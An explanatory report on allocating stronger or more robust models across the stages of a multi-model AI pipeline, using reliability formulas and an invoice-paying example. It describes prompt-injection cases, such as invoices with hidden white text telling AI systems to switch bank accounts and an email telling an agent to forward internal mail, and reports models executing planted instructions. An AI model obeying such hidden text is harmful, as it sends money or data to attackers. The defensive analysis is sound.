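# Which stage of a multi-model AI pipeline should get the strongest or most robust model

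## What a multi-model pipeline is and what there is to allocate

A multi-model pipeline is a system in which several AI models, usually large language models, handle one task, each passing its output to the next. Each model fills one stage, which studies of agent teams call a role. An agent is a language model that can call tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a bank's payment service. Whoever builds the pipeline has to choose a model for each stage. The best models cost many times more than the cheap ones, and some are much easier to trick than others, so the choice affects the running cost, the share of tasks completed correctly and the damage an outsider can do.

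A single model could do the whole task, and often does. One reason to split the work is that a single model can fail on long tasks. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites MCP-Atlas, a test of open-ended tool use on which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two leading models of spring 2026, each passed only about half the tasks when working alone. Many failures came from refusals, missed chances to use a tool, or loops of tool calls that grew the model's input past 600,000 tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and providers charge by the token.) Giving the plan to one model and the tool calls to another keeps the goal separate from the text those calls produce. Splitting can also be expensive. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a 90.2% gain in accuracy from a multi-agent research system that used about 15 times as many tokens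 as the single agent, while the coding company Cognition warned that adding roles carelessly can multiply the cost without a matching gain.

### What each stage does

A reader turns outside material, such as emails or scanned documents, into a short record for the later stages. Many pipelines have no separate reader, so the planner or executor reads the material directly.

The planner breaks the task into steps. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for planner-executor systems, describes a travel assistant whose planner works out the dates, destination, party size and budget from the request, then sets subtasks such as searching for flights and comparing hotels. The planner in *PEAR* may look at the accounts and calendars it plans for, but its instructions forbid it to call any tool that changes them.

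The executor makes changes by carrying out the planner's steps, usually through tool calls. According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, it can be much simpler and cheaper than the planner. The system in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) goes further. Its executors receive only their own subtask and the context they need for it, never the original task, and the small model GPT-4o-mini was sufficient for this role. However, an executor that isn't given the purpose of a step is poorly equipped to detect that the step makes no sense.

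A verifier checks another stage's output and can send it back. It may check the plan before the executor starts or the results afterwards, and it may be a person or a fixed set of rules instead of a model. The verifier that Jiang and colleagues tested checks whether the plan is complete, whether the executor can carry it out and whether the steps depend on each other in the right order. It can return the plan at most twice, and it approves the plan unless it finds a concrete defect, because language models told to look for faults tend to report too many. The choice of verifier model also matters. The judges in *VReAct* (2026), which builds verification into an agent, ran on the same model as the agent and so shared its blind spots.

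Memory holds a record of earlier steps in the same task and needs no model of its own. Dong and colleagues distinguish four arrangements: the planner and executor each have their own memory, they share one, only the planner has one, or neither does. A false entry in memory can reappear at every later step.

### An assistant that pays invoices

A company might use a pipeline to pay the invoices its suppliers email. The first stage, the reader, extracts the supplier, amount, due date and bank account from each invoice. The planner compares these records with the company's orders and decides what to pay and when. The executor, the only stage with access to the bank, makes the payments. The company may add a fourth stage, a verifier, to check the planner's list of payments before the executor makes them.

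An accident might start when a supplier sends a reminder for an invoice that the company has already paid. The reader copies the amount and the account correctly but leaves out the word "reminder". The planner treats the invoice as a valid bill and schedules payment, and the executor pays it a second time. Nobody intended harm, and the planner and the executor both acted reasonably on the input they received.

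In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused this kind of trouble by taking tasks that agents could do and changing one input at a time, removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or putting in something wrong. All ten models tested did worse, with an average relative loss of 21.8% on professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and 26.4% on tasks across software applications. They then examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the clean task but failed on the altered one. The model rarely checked the altered input and often passed the error on, much as the planner does with the missing reminder.

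The deliberate attack on the invoice assistant uses prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that a model will process. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, so it can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction from its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instruction and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without having to choose a victim.

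A fraudster sends the invoice assistant what looks like a bill from a known supplier, using white text on the white page to tell any AI system that the supplier has changed banks and to give a new account number. If the reader follows the instruction, it puts the new number in the usual place in its record. The planner never sees the invoice and has little reason to object, so the executor sends the money to the fraudster.

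*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a real campaign much like this, which the firm Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The senders impersonated a cybersecurity company and billed for around $88,000, usually writing to the target's financial controller. They also posed as the target's own founders or chief executive and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The message looked like ordinary invoice fraud to a human reader, but it also carried an instruction for AI agents, in white one-pixel type and in an encoding that mail programs do not display.

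### Capability and robustness

Capability is how often a model does its stage's job correctly on ordinary inputs. Robustness is how well it keeps doing that job when someone tries to mislead it. Researchers usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a public competition to measure this vulnerability. 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and correlated only weakly with capability.

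A low success rate per attempt can still mean a large risk, because attackers try again. On a benchmark that grew out of the competition, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). If every attempt had the same independent chance, the rate for 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%. The gap suggests that some scenarios are easy to attack while others resist repeated attempts. These rates are comparable only within one version of a test. Claude Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July 2026 and 4.8% in Anthropic's September figures, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

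*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of capability without robustness. It tested 19 models on software and file-management tasks, with malicious instructions planted in the files and program output they would read. Without an attack, GPT-5 completed 92.5% of the tasks and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano completed 65.0%. Under attack, the planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and against GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. Replacing the small model with the large one would have got far more work done but let about three times as many attacks succeed. GPT-5 often seemed to treat the planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It still finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a test that measured only task completion would have missed most of the damage.

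A low attack rate may also reflect a model that got little done and so had fewer chances to do harm. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the 3.2% they recorded for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as robustness, because a spending cap cut those runs short.

More capable models are not always easier to attack. Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, was also the hardest to mislead. Attackers beat the other two versions within 15 attempts 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. In Anthropic's September figures, attackers beat Claude Fable 5.1, then one of the strongest models on general tasks, 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 24% to 53% for most other companies' models. Buyers can sometimes get both capability and robustness in one model, but they can't identify such a model from its capability score alone.

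### What a budget can buy

The most obvious purchase is a more capable model for one of the stages. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). MiniMax-M2.7, the cheapest of the four rented models in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, cost $0.40 and $1.60 in April 2026. The same upgrade can cost much more for the executor than for the planner. Jiang and colleagues found that the executor reads roughly 200 times as many tokens as the planner writes, mostly tool results, and costs a median of six times as much per task.

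The company could instead choose a model because it is hard to mislead, and that model may be the cheaper one, as with GPT-5-Nano. It could also keep its present model and harden it. When Nguyen and colleagues added explicit warnings against injected instructions on a selection of tasks where attacks worked especially well, the average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The warnings also affected task completion, which rose sharply for one Gemini model but fell 16.9 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B, a small open model. The company would therefore have to measure capability again after hardening a stage.

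An extra check may be a full verifier or something smaller. Anthropic's products check incoming material for text that resembles an injected instruction, and Claude Code, its programming agent, also has a check that blocks dangerous actions before they run. A verifier need not be expensive, even with a strong model, because it may make few calls. The judges in *VReAct* made one or two calls per subtask, while the executor made seven to thirteen. But checks vary widely in quality. Two ready-made guard models that Nguyen and colleagues tried left the attack success rate at about 44%, far higher than the rate with written warnings.

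Tighter permissions limit what a stage can do, whatever its model concludes. The company could let the executor pay only accounts on an approved list, and require a telephone call to the supplier before anyone adds an account. *The Framing Gap* (2026), a study of how injected instructions make agents leak data, found that a list of allowed destinations held up well, as did a strict separation between the model that reads outside text and the model that plans. Both work without recognising the malicious text. At the other extreme, a single agent can read email, place orders and release payments, which PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) describes as collapsing decades of financial controls into a single identity. Permissions take staff time, delay some honest payments, and stop only the problems their author anticipated. The approved list blocks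 the fraudster's account but allows the duplicate payment, because that goes to the supplier's real account. A rule against paying the same invoice number twice would stop the duplicate but not the payment to the fraudster.

### Two questions

The company must answer two separate questions. The first is where a stronger model would most raise the success rate, which is the share of ordinary invoices the pipeline handles correctly from end to end. The second is where added robustness would most reduce expected harm. For a single type of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed against the whole pipeline, times the loss from each success. Both answers depend on how the stages combine, since a system's performance can depend on its weakest stage, its best stage or the sum of its stages' efforts.

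The stage that most needs a stronger model can differ from the stage that most needs a more robust one, as some invented figures show. Suppose that the planner misjudges four ordinary invoices in every hundred and the reader misreads one. A better planner could prevent up to four errors per hundred invoices and a better reader at most one, so the stronger model should go to the planner. Now suppose that ten fraudulent invoices arrive each month, each for $88,000, that 5% of them deceive the reader, and that the later stages pass on whatever the reader gives them. The expected loss is 10 × 0.05 × $88,000, or $44,000 a month. Halving the reader's attack success rate saves $22,000 a month but doesn't change the share of honest invoices that the company pays correctly. If the company already has a well-kept list of approved accounts, most of that saving disappears, because the executor would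 have refused the payments anyway.

The mistakes also differ in cost, because an honest supplier will usually return a duplicate payment, while a fraudster will keep the money. Counting successful tasks gives both errors the same weight.

The answers can also coincide. Dong and colleagues found that a weak planner harmed ordinary performance more than a weak executor did, and that attacks on the planner succeeded most often. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that the stage limiting ordinary performance changes with the kind of work. Even where the two answers are the same stage today, buying a stronger model affects them differently. Ordinary errors stay where the work is difficult, but a fraudster who finds that the company has hardened its reader can look for another way in, such as the supplier records that the planner consults. The value of protecting the reader therefore depends on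 how well the company has protected everything else.

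## How the reliability of the stages combines

To work out what a stronger model is worth at one stage, the company needs a formula that calculates the pipeline's success from the success of its stages. Economists developed one family of these formulas for people contributing effort to a shared good, and engineers developed another for machines whose parts break.

### Three rules for effort

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies to computer systems three rules that the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined in 1983. Write x₁ and x₂ for the effort that two people put into a system. The probability that the system works is P(F), where P rises with F and F combines the two efforts in one of these ways:

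- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂
- Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂)
- Best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂)

Varian illustrates the rules with the defence of a city. The total-effort rule applies if the strength of the city's one wall depends on the combined work of all the builders. The weakest-link rule applies if the wall varies in height and its lowest point decides whether the defence holds. The best-shot rule applies if the city has several walls and only the highest matters. Varian adds that many systems mix the three.

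The best place to put one more day of work depends on the rule. Under total effort, the day is worth the same anywhere. Under the weakest link, it helps only at the lowest point, and if two sections are equally low, raising one of them achieves nothing. Under the best shot, it should go to the highest wall, because work on a lower wall is wasted unless that wall becomes the highest. Varian also asks who does the work when each builder hopes the others will, a problem the company avoids as long as it owns every stage.

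### Series and parallel structures

The company can't observe effort directly, but it can count how often each stage handles an ordinary invoice correctly, and reliability theory uses such counts. Huseby and Dahl, in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications*, give each component a state X, which is 1 if the component works and 0 if it doesn't. A series structure works only if every component works, so its state is the product X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ. A parallel structure works if at least one component works, so its state is 1 − (1 − X₁)(1 − X₂)…(1 − Xₙ). Because each state is 0 or 1, the first expression equals the minimum of the states and the second equals the maximum. On any single invoice, a series structure therefore follows the weakest-link rule exactly, and a parallel structure follows the best-shot rule exactly.

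Over many invoices the picture changes. Let pᵢ be the reliability of stage i, meaning the share of invoices it handles correctly. If the stages fail independently of each other, the reliability R of the whole system is

- series: R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- parallel: R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose the reader has a reliability of 0.99, the planner 0.90 and the executor 0.95. Of 1,000 invoices, the reader misreads 10 and passes on 990 correct records. The planner gets a tenth of those wrong, or 99, which leaves 891. The executor mishandles 5% of the remainder, about 45, so about 846 invoices come out right. The formula gives the same answer, 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.846. This is lower than the 0.90 reliability of the planner, the weakest stage, because different stages fail on different invoices.

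A parallel structure is more reliable than its best component. If two readers with reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80 both read every invoice, and something always picks the correct record when either reader produces it, R is 1 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.98.

### What a small improvement is worth

The marginal importance of a stage is the rate at which R rises with that stage's reliability, ∂R/∂pᵢ. Engineers call it Birnbaum importance. Huseby and Dahl show that, for independent components, it equals the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the system works if the component works and fails if it fails. In a series structure, a stage is critical when all the other stages work, so its marginal importance is the product of their reliabilities. A better planner helps only with invoices that the reader and the executor both handle correctly, a share of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405.

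| Stage | Reliability | Marginal importance | R gained from +0.01 (product) | R gained from +0.01 (strict weakest link) | R gained from a perfect stage (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.99 | 0.8550 | 0.0086 | 0 | 0.009 |
| Planner | 0.90 | 0.9405 | 0.0094 | 0.0100 | 0.094 |
| Executor | 0.95 | 0.8910 | 0.0089 | 0 | 0.045 |

In a series structure, the least reliable stage always has the highest marginal importance, because a stage's marginal importance is the product of the other stages' reliabilities, and that product is largest when the lowest figure is left out. But a gain of 0.01 at the planner adds only 10% more to the pipeline's reliability than the same gain at the reader, so a modest difference in price could reverse the choice. Under a strict weakest-link rule, no difference in price could reverse it, because improving the reader or the executor would achieve nothing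 until the planner had caught up.

The last column of the table separates the stages far more. Marginal importance doesn't account for the planner having ten points to gain and the reader only one. Zhang, Portillo and Kezunovic, in *Reliability and Component Importance Analysis of All-Digital Protection Systems*, met the same problem with the equipment that protects electrical grids. In one design, the network switches and the network cabling had almost the same Birnbaum importance, although the cabling failed less than a third as often. They therefore also calculated criticality importance, which multiplies marginal importance by the component's failure rate and divides by the failure rate of the system. This gave 0.257 for the switches and 0.077 for the cabling.

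For the invoice assistant, criticality importance is 0.61 for the planner, 0.29 for the executor and 0.06 for the reader, so a perfect planner would remove 61% of the pipeline's failures. Zhang and colleagues recommend Birnbaum importance when a designer can raise every component's reliability by the same amount with the same effort, and criticality importance when only unreliable components can improve. A company that replaces one model with another can seldom improve every stage equally. The new model might halve a stage's errors, which would lower the error rate by five percentage points at the planner and half a point at the reader.

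In a parallel structure the ranking reverses, and the most reliable component has the highest marginal importance. A component is critical only when all the others fail, so its marginal importance is the product of their failure rates. With the two readers above, raising the better reader's reliability by 0.01 adds 0.002 to the reliability of the whole, while the same gain at the worse reader adds 0.001. The better reader's improvement adds more because it counts when the worse reader fails, and the worse reader fails more often.

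### Which arrangements follow which rule

A chain of steps resembles a series structure, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?*, tested whether such a chain follows the minimum or the product. They built a software team with five roles (product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester) and had it write the game Snake. They started with a fairly strong model, Qwen Plus, in every role, then put a weaker model, Qwen1.5-32b, into one role at a time and recorded what fraction of its original performance the team kept. Finally, they weakened several roles together, starting at the front of the chain. These teams generally did worse than teams with only the most damaging of those weak roles, so the minimum was too optimistic. Multiplying the fractions from the single replacements predicted the results well. The engineer was the only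 role in which a weak model alone was enough to make the project fail.

This is direct evidence that the stages' reliabilities multiply, though it comes from one simple program and about ten runs per team. The fractions also measure damage to the finished game rather than how often each role did its own job correctly, which is what the series formula requires.

Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, point out that two agents working side by side form a parallel structure only if one correct result is enough. If the company checks an invoice against its orders and against its list of accounts at the same time, and needs both checks to be right, their reliabilities multiply just as they would if the checks ran one after the other.

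Total effort applies to work that the company can divide. If three readers each take a third of the invoices, the number read correctly is the sum of their correct readings, so a one-point gain in accuracy adds the same amount to the total whichever reader improves.

The best-shot rule fits several solvers that attempt the same task, provided a selector recognises a correct answer whenever one of them finds it. Software with thorough tests comes close. Most other work has no such selector, and designers often use a majority vote. With three independent solvers, a vote has reliability R = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃, which can be lower than that of the best solver alone. Solvers at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70 together reach only 0.921, because the two weaker ones outvote the best one when it is right more often than they correct it when it is wrong. Huseby and Dahl show that the best solver in a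 vote has the highest marginal importance if all three are right more than half the time, and the worst solver has it if all three are right less than half the time.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with real models. Three models read web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the hazard statements for each substance. On substances with two or more statements, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash in 7 of 69 and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed in 1 of 70. Voting would therefore help a company that would otherwise have chosen Qwen, but not one that would have chosen GPT-5-mini. The figures are rough because the study covered only nine substances, each repeated ten times.

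The vote failed once, when a server error had removed one model's answer and one of the two remaining models had left out a statement. The procedure that combines the answers is also a component, in series with all the solvers. If it fails with probability v, and the solvers produce a wrong majority with probability w, the whole group fails with probability v + (1 − v)w. Adding solvers cannot bring that below v. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that a combining procedure that failed 5% of the time would largely erase the vote's advantage over the middle model.

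Most pipelines are mixtures. Yang and Zhu treat each group of agents in them as one module, find each module's reliability, and multiply the results. Suppose the company replaces its planner with three planners and a voter. If each planner has a reliability of 0.90, they fail independently, and the voter never fails, the module's reliability is 0.972 and the pipeline's is 0.99 × 0.972 × 0.95 = 0.914, up from 0.846. The vote can't help when the reader has copied the wrong amount, because all three planners work from the same record.

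### When the stages fail together

The figure of 0.914 is too high if the three planners are copies of one model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested whether agents fail independently, using 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. A fixed program scored whether each agent had kept to its rules. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different company made no significant further difference.

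Voting is less reliable when agents tend to fail on the same tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of three agents that each succeed 61% of the time, the rate they measured for agents on the same model. If the agents failed independently, a two-out-of-three vote would fail 33.8% of the time, but under one pattern of overlap consistent with their data, it would fail about 37% of the time.

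In a series structure, by contrast, shared failures raise reliability. Two independent agents that each succeed 61% of the time would both succeed on 37% of tasks. With the 90% overlap, both succeed on about 59%, nearly as often as one agent alone. The second stage adds few failures because the first agent has already failed on most of the tasks that the second would fail. A chain built from one model can therefore be nearly as reliable as its weakest stage.

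The stage reliabilities limit how far the product can be from R, whatever the overlap. For n stages in series, R can't exceed the lowest stage reliability, and it can't fall below p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or below zero if that expression is negative. For the invoice assistant, R is between 0.84 and 0.90.

The two ends of the range correspond to two of Varian's rules. R is 0.90 if the reader and the executor fail only on invoices that the planner also gets wrong. Only a better planner can then raise R, as under the weakest link. R is 0.84 if no two stages ever fail on the same invoice. The failure rates then add up, so improving any stage by 0.01 raises R by 0.01, as under total effort. If the stages fail independently, R is the product, 0.846, which is near the bottom of the range because rare independent failures seldom coincide. So when stages are reliable and fail independently, the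 size of the improvement each purchase brings matters much more than which stage it improves. With unreliable stages the range is too wide to be useful, since four stages at 0.75 could give anything from 0 to 0.75.

Multiplying the stages' separate success rates can give a large error in long chains. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) had 19 models carry out chains of up to 20 connected requests to software services, and also try each part separately. For chains of two parts, the product of the separate success rates matched the observed rate almost exactly, at about 84%. For chains of 20 it predicted 41.4%, while the models completed 74.4%, leaving aside two environments in which no model passed at that length. One reason is that the grading checked only the final result and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. A slip elsewhere didn't count as a failure, so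 the chain wasn't strictly a series structure. The other reason is that a model that copes with the early parts of an environment tends to cope with the later ones. Wan and colleagues don't estimate how much each reason contributes to the gap. Their chains also used one model throughout, and success at one stage would probably be less closely linked to success at the others in a pipeline of different models.

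The product becomes exact, whatever the overlap, if the company measures each stage in the right way. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the example of two steps that each succeed half the time, depending on the toss of a coin. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds, although multiplying the two rates gives a quarter. The remedy is the chain rule of probability, which multiplies conditional success rates:

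R = P(reader right) × P(planner right, given that the reader was right) × P(executor right, given that both were right)

The company should therefore calculate the executor's 0.95 only from invoices that reached it with a correct plan, as in the count of 1,000 invoices above. Testing the executor on a separate set of sample payments could give a different number.

### When one stage changes another's reliability

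Conditional rates can change when the company replaces a model. If a new planner raises planning reliability from 0.90 to 0.94 and the executor stays at 0.95, R rises from 0.846 to 0.884. But the additional invoices that the new planner gets right may be the complicated ones. If the executor handles only 80% of those, R rises only to 0.878. The new planner might instead write clearer steps for every invoice, which could raise the executor's rate to 0.96 and R to 0.893. Marginal importance misses both effects because it is calculated with the other stages held fixed.

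A model's reliability also depends on the role it fills. In one comparison by Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4-pro as planner and Hunyuan-3-preview as executor completed 65.8% of the tasks. With the roles swapped, they completed 31.1%. A single capability score for each model could not predict both results.

The company also can't judge a planner by how good its plans look. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found at most a weak correlation, 0.181, between a plan's judged quality and task success. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V4's step-by-step plans were rated highest, and it completed 64% of tasks with them. Its plans built around search were rated lower, but it completed 91% of tasks with those. A good plan may also not be enough if the executor is weak. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), web agents given human-written plans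 reached the goal only 36.4% of the time. If a better planner could at best match the human plans, it couldn't raise that system's success rate above 36.4%.

The series formula also treats a failure at any stage as final, and studies disagree about how often a later stage can recover from an earlier failure. Dong and colleagues found that with a weak planner, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system scored only about 30%, even when the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash executed the plans. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traced the vast majority of unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan in the first step. But on a benchmark of medical-record tasks, Jiang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 as executor scored between 86.7% and 93.3% with every planner they tried, so a strong executor there made up for most differences between planners.

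Differences in the information later stages receive may explain part of the disagreement. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, ran 120 arithmetic problems through a four-stage pipeline and made the first stage pass on a wrong answer every time. With the three models for which this fault measurably reduced accuracy, the pipeline kept 23% to 37% of its normal accuracy when each later stage received only its predecessor's message, and about 70% when the later stages also received the original problem. Blanking out the words of the problem removed the gain, so the gain came from the problem's content and not from a longer prompt. Most of it came from showing the problem to the stage right after the fault, which added about 60 tokens per problem with Qwen3-14B.

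The same experiment showed that handoffs can lose information even when no stage makes a mistake. With no fault, Qwen3-14B solved 83.3% of the problems in a single call, 56.7% as a strict four-stage pipeline, and 86.7% as a pipeline in which every stage saw the problem. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports a loss of up to 40 percentage points at the interfaces between stages. A handoff is in effect another link in the series. If each of the two handoffs in the invoice assistant preserved all the necessary information 99% of the time, R would fall from 0.846 to 0.830.

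Recovery can change which stage matters most. Suppose that the executor can see the original invoice and the company's orders, and that it still makes the right payment in a share r of the cases where the planner was wrong. Then

R = 0.99 × (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × r)

The planner's marginal importance is now 0.99 × (0.95 − r), because a correct plan gains nothing on an invoice that the executor would have rescued. Once r passes 0.05, a point gained at the executor raises R more than a point gained at the planner. Once r passes about 0.08, a point gained at the reader also raises R more than one at the planner, although the planner is still the least reliable stage. At r = 0.5, R is 0.896, and a perfect planner or a perfect executor would add the same 0.045. Showing the executor the original invoice is a simple way to get this recovery, but it also lets a fraudster's hidden text reach the only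 stage with access to the bank.

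## Finding the stage that limits performance

The reliabilities in the invoice example so far are made up, and a real company would have to measure its own. It could swap the models and count how many test invoices the whole pipeline then handles correctly. Grading each stage separately is less direct. It requires checking every record the reader produces and every decision the planner makes, which takes a lot of staff time, and it doesn't show how a different planner would change the executor's results.

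### Running every combination

The company needs a weak model, such as the one it already uses, and a stronger one it might buy. It runs the same test invoices through every combination of the two models across the stages. This takes 2ⁿ runs for n stages, so a three-stage pipeline needs eight. The stage that limits performance is the one where the stronger model brings the largest gain.

The gain can depend on which stage the company upgrades first. A better planner may achieve little while the executor is weak and a lot once the executor is strong, or the reverse. The Shapley value, which comes from the branch of game theory that studies how partners should share a joint gain, averages over every possible order. With a planner and an executor there are two orders. Write a(S,W) for the accuracy with a strong planner and a weak executor, a(W,S) for the accuracy with a weak planner and a strong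 executor, and so on. Then

- value of the planner upgrade = ½[a(S,W) − a(W,W)] + ½[a(S,S) − a(W,S)]
- value of the executor upgrade = ½[a(W,S) − a(W,W)] + ½[a(S,S) − a(S,W)]

Jiang and colleagues applied these formulas to FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial documents. They used Qwen3.5-4B as the weak model and Qwen3.5-27B as the strong one.

| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
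|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Strong planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

Upgrading the planner lowered accuracy by 8.7 points with the weak executor and by 2.7 points with the strong one, so the upgrade's value, the average of the two changes, is −5.7 points. Upgrading the executor raised accuracy by 31.3 points with the weak planner and by 37.3 points with the strong one, for a value of +34.3 points. The executor is therefore the limiting stage, and paying for a larger planner would have made the answers slightly worse.

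The two values add up to 28.6 points, the gain from upgrading both stages. Subtracting the second formula from the first leaves a(S,W) − a(W,S), so with two stages the company can find the better single upgrade by comparing only the two mixed teams, which scored 20.0% and 60.0% here. It can then compare the better team with the all-weak run to see whether that upgrade improves on the present pipeline, and with the all-strong run to decide whether to buy the other upgrade as well.

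Three stages can be upgraded in six different orders. Suppose the stronger model halves the errors at every stage of the invoice assistant, raising reliability from 0.99 to 0.995 for the reader, from 0.90 to 0.95 for the planner and from 0.95 to 0.975 for the executor. Under the series formula, the pipeline's reliability rises from 0.846 to 0.922. Averaged over the six orders, the planner upgrade accounts for 4.8 percentage points of that gain, the executor upgrade for 2.3 and the reader upgrade for 0.4. A company that trusted the series formula could calculate these contributions without running all eight combinations of models. But the formula could not have predicted the FinanceBench result, because it implies that a more reliable stage never lowers the reliability of the whole pipeline.

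### When the order of upgrades matters

Averaging an upgrade's effect over the possible upgrade orders can hide large differences between them. Jiang and colleagues tested the same two Qwen models on SWEBench-Lite, a benchmark of bugs in open-source software. Upgrading the executor lowered the score by 8.4 points with the weak planner and raised it by 7.3 with the strong planner. The executor's Shapley value is about −0.5 because these effects nearly cancel. The best of the four teams used the strong model in both stages, so the executor is worth upgrading, but only once the planner has been upgraded.

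With a different pair of models on the same bugs, the gains from upgrading the planner and the executor partly overlapped. Moving the planner from MiniMax-M2.7 to GLM-5.1 added 34.5 points if it was upgraded first and 16.0 if it was upgraded second. The same change to the executor added 31.8 points if made first and 13.3 if made second. Either upgrade alone gave about two-thirds of the combined gain.

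Upgrading both stages can also be worse than upgrading one. On MCP-Atlas, the test of open-ended tool use, the small model GPT-OSS-20B scored 18.7% when used in both stages, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 29.8%. The small model as planner with the large one as executor scored 38.8%. A company that tested only the all-weak and all-strong teams would have upgraded both stages and scored nine points lower than if it had upgraded only the executor. The Shapley values help describe where the difficulty lies, but the company should use the table of raw results to decide which stages to upgrade.

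### How the limiting stage varies with the work

FinanceBench, SWEBench-Lite and MCP-Atlas are three of the five domains in AgentCARD, Jiang and colleagues' benchmark suite. The other two are MedAgentBench, which tests work with medical records, and IMO-AnswerBench, which has olympiad mathematics problems that the models solve using Python. In each domain, the researchers ran all 16 planner-executor pairs of four rented models (GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4), as well as teams that included open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They kept the planner's and executor's instructions the same in every domain so that differences between teams would come from the models. They also added a verifier in a small pilot.

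They calculated Shapley values in three deployment modes. In the open-weight mode, both models came from one downloadable family. In the API mode, where the provider runs the model, the upgrade was from MiniMax-M2.7 to GLM-5.1. The hybrid mode upgraded an API planner and a downloaded executor. The table lists the value of the planner upgrade, then the executor upgrade, in percentage points.

| Domain | Open-weight | API | Hybrid |
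|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | +29.0 / +3.0 | +11.7 / +5.0 | +5.0 / +5.0 |
| FinanceBench | −5.7 / +34.3 | 0.0 / +6.0 | +6.7 / +9.4 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | −3.1 / +28.1 | 0.0 / +3.1 | +5.6 / +8.1 |
| MCP-Atlas | −1.5 / +12.6 | +1.4 / +2.5 | +2.0 / +5.9 |
| SWEBench-Lite (Qwen models in the open-weight mode) | +20.0 / −0.5 | +25.3 / +22.6 | +8.9 / +0.4 |

The planner limited performance on MedAgentBench, while the executor limited it on FinanceBench, IMO-AnswerBench and MCP-Atlas. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the kind of work each benchmark requires. A MedAgentBench question depends mostly on choosing the right request to the records system, which the planner does. The other three involve long series of tool calls or document searches, which give the executor more chances to make mistakes. On SWEBench-Lite, which stage limited performance depended on the strength of the models.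 With the Qwen models, only upgrading the planner helped, while with the rented models, upgrading either stage helped a great deal.

The differences between teams in the open-weight mode are large enough to trust. The API results are much less certain, because the two mixed teams never differed by more than 6.7 points. Jiang and colleagues give each accuracy a margin of two to three points either way, which looks too narrow. Every FinanceBench score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 150, and with 150 independent questions the usual 95% margin around a score of 50% is about eight points. The MedAgentBench scores in the API mode are consistent with a set of 60 tasks, and if that is the size of the set, the planner's lead there is only four tasks. Still, apart from one tie, the two teams ranked in the same order in both modes in every domain, which would be unlikely if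 the small differences were pure chance. There is therefore good evidence that the limiting stage depends on the work, although several individual entries in the table are not well supported.

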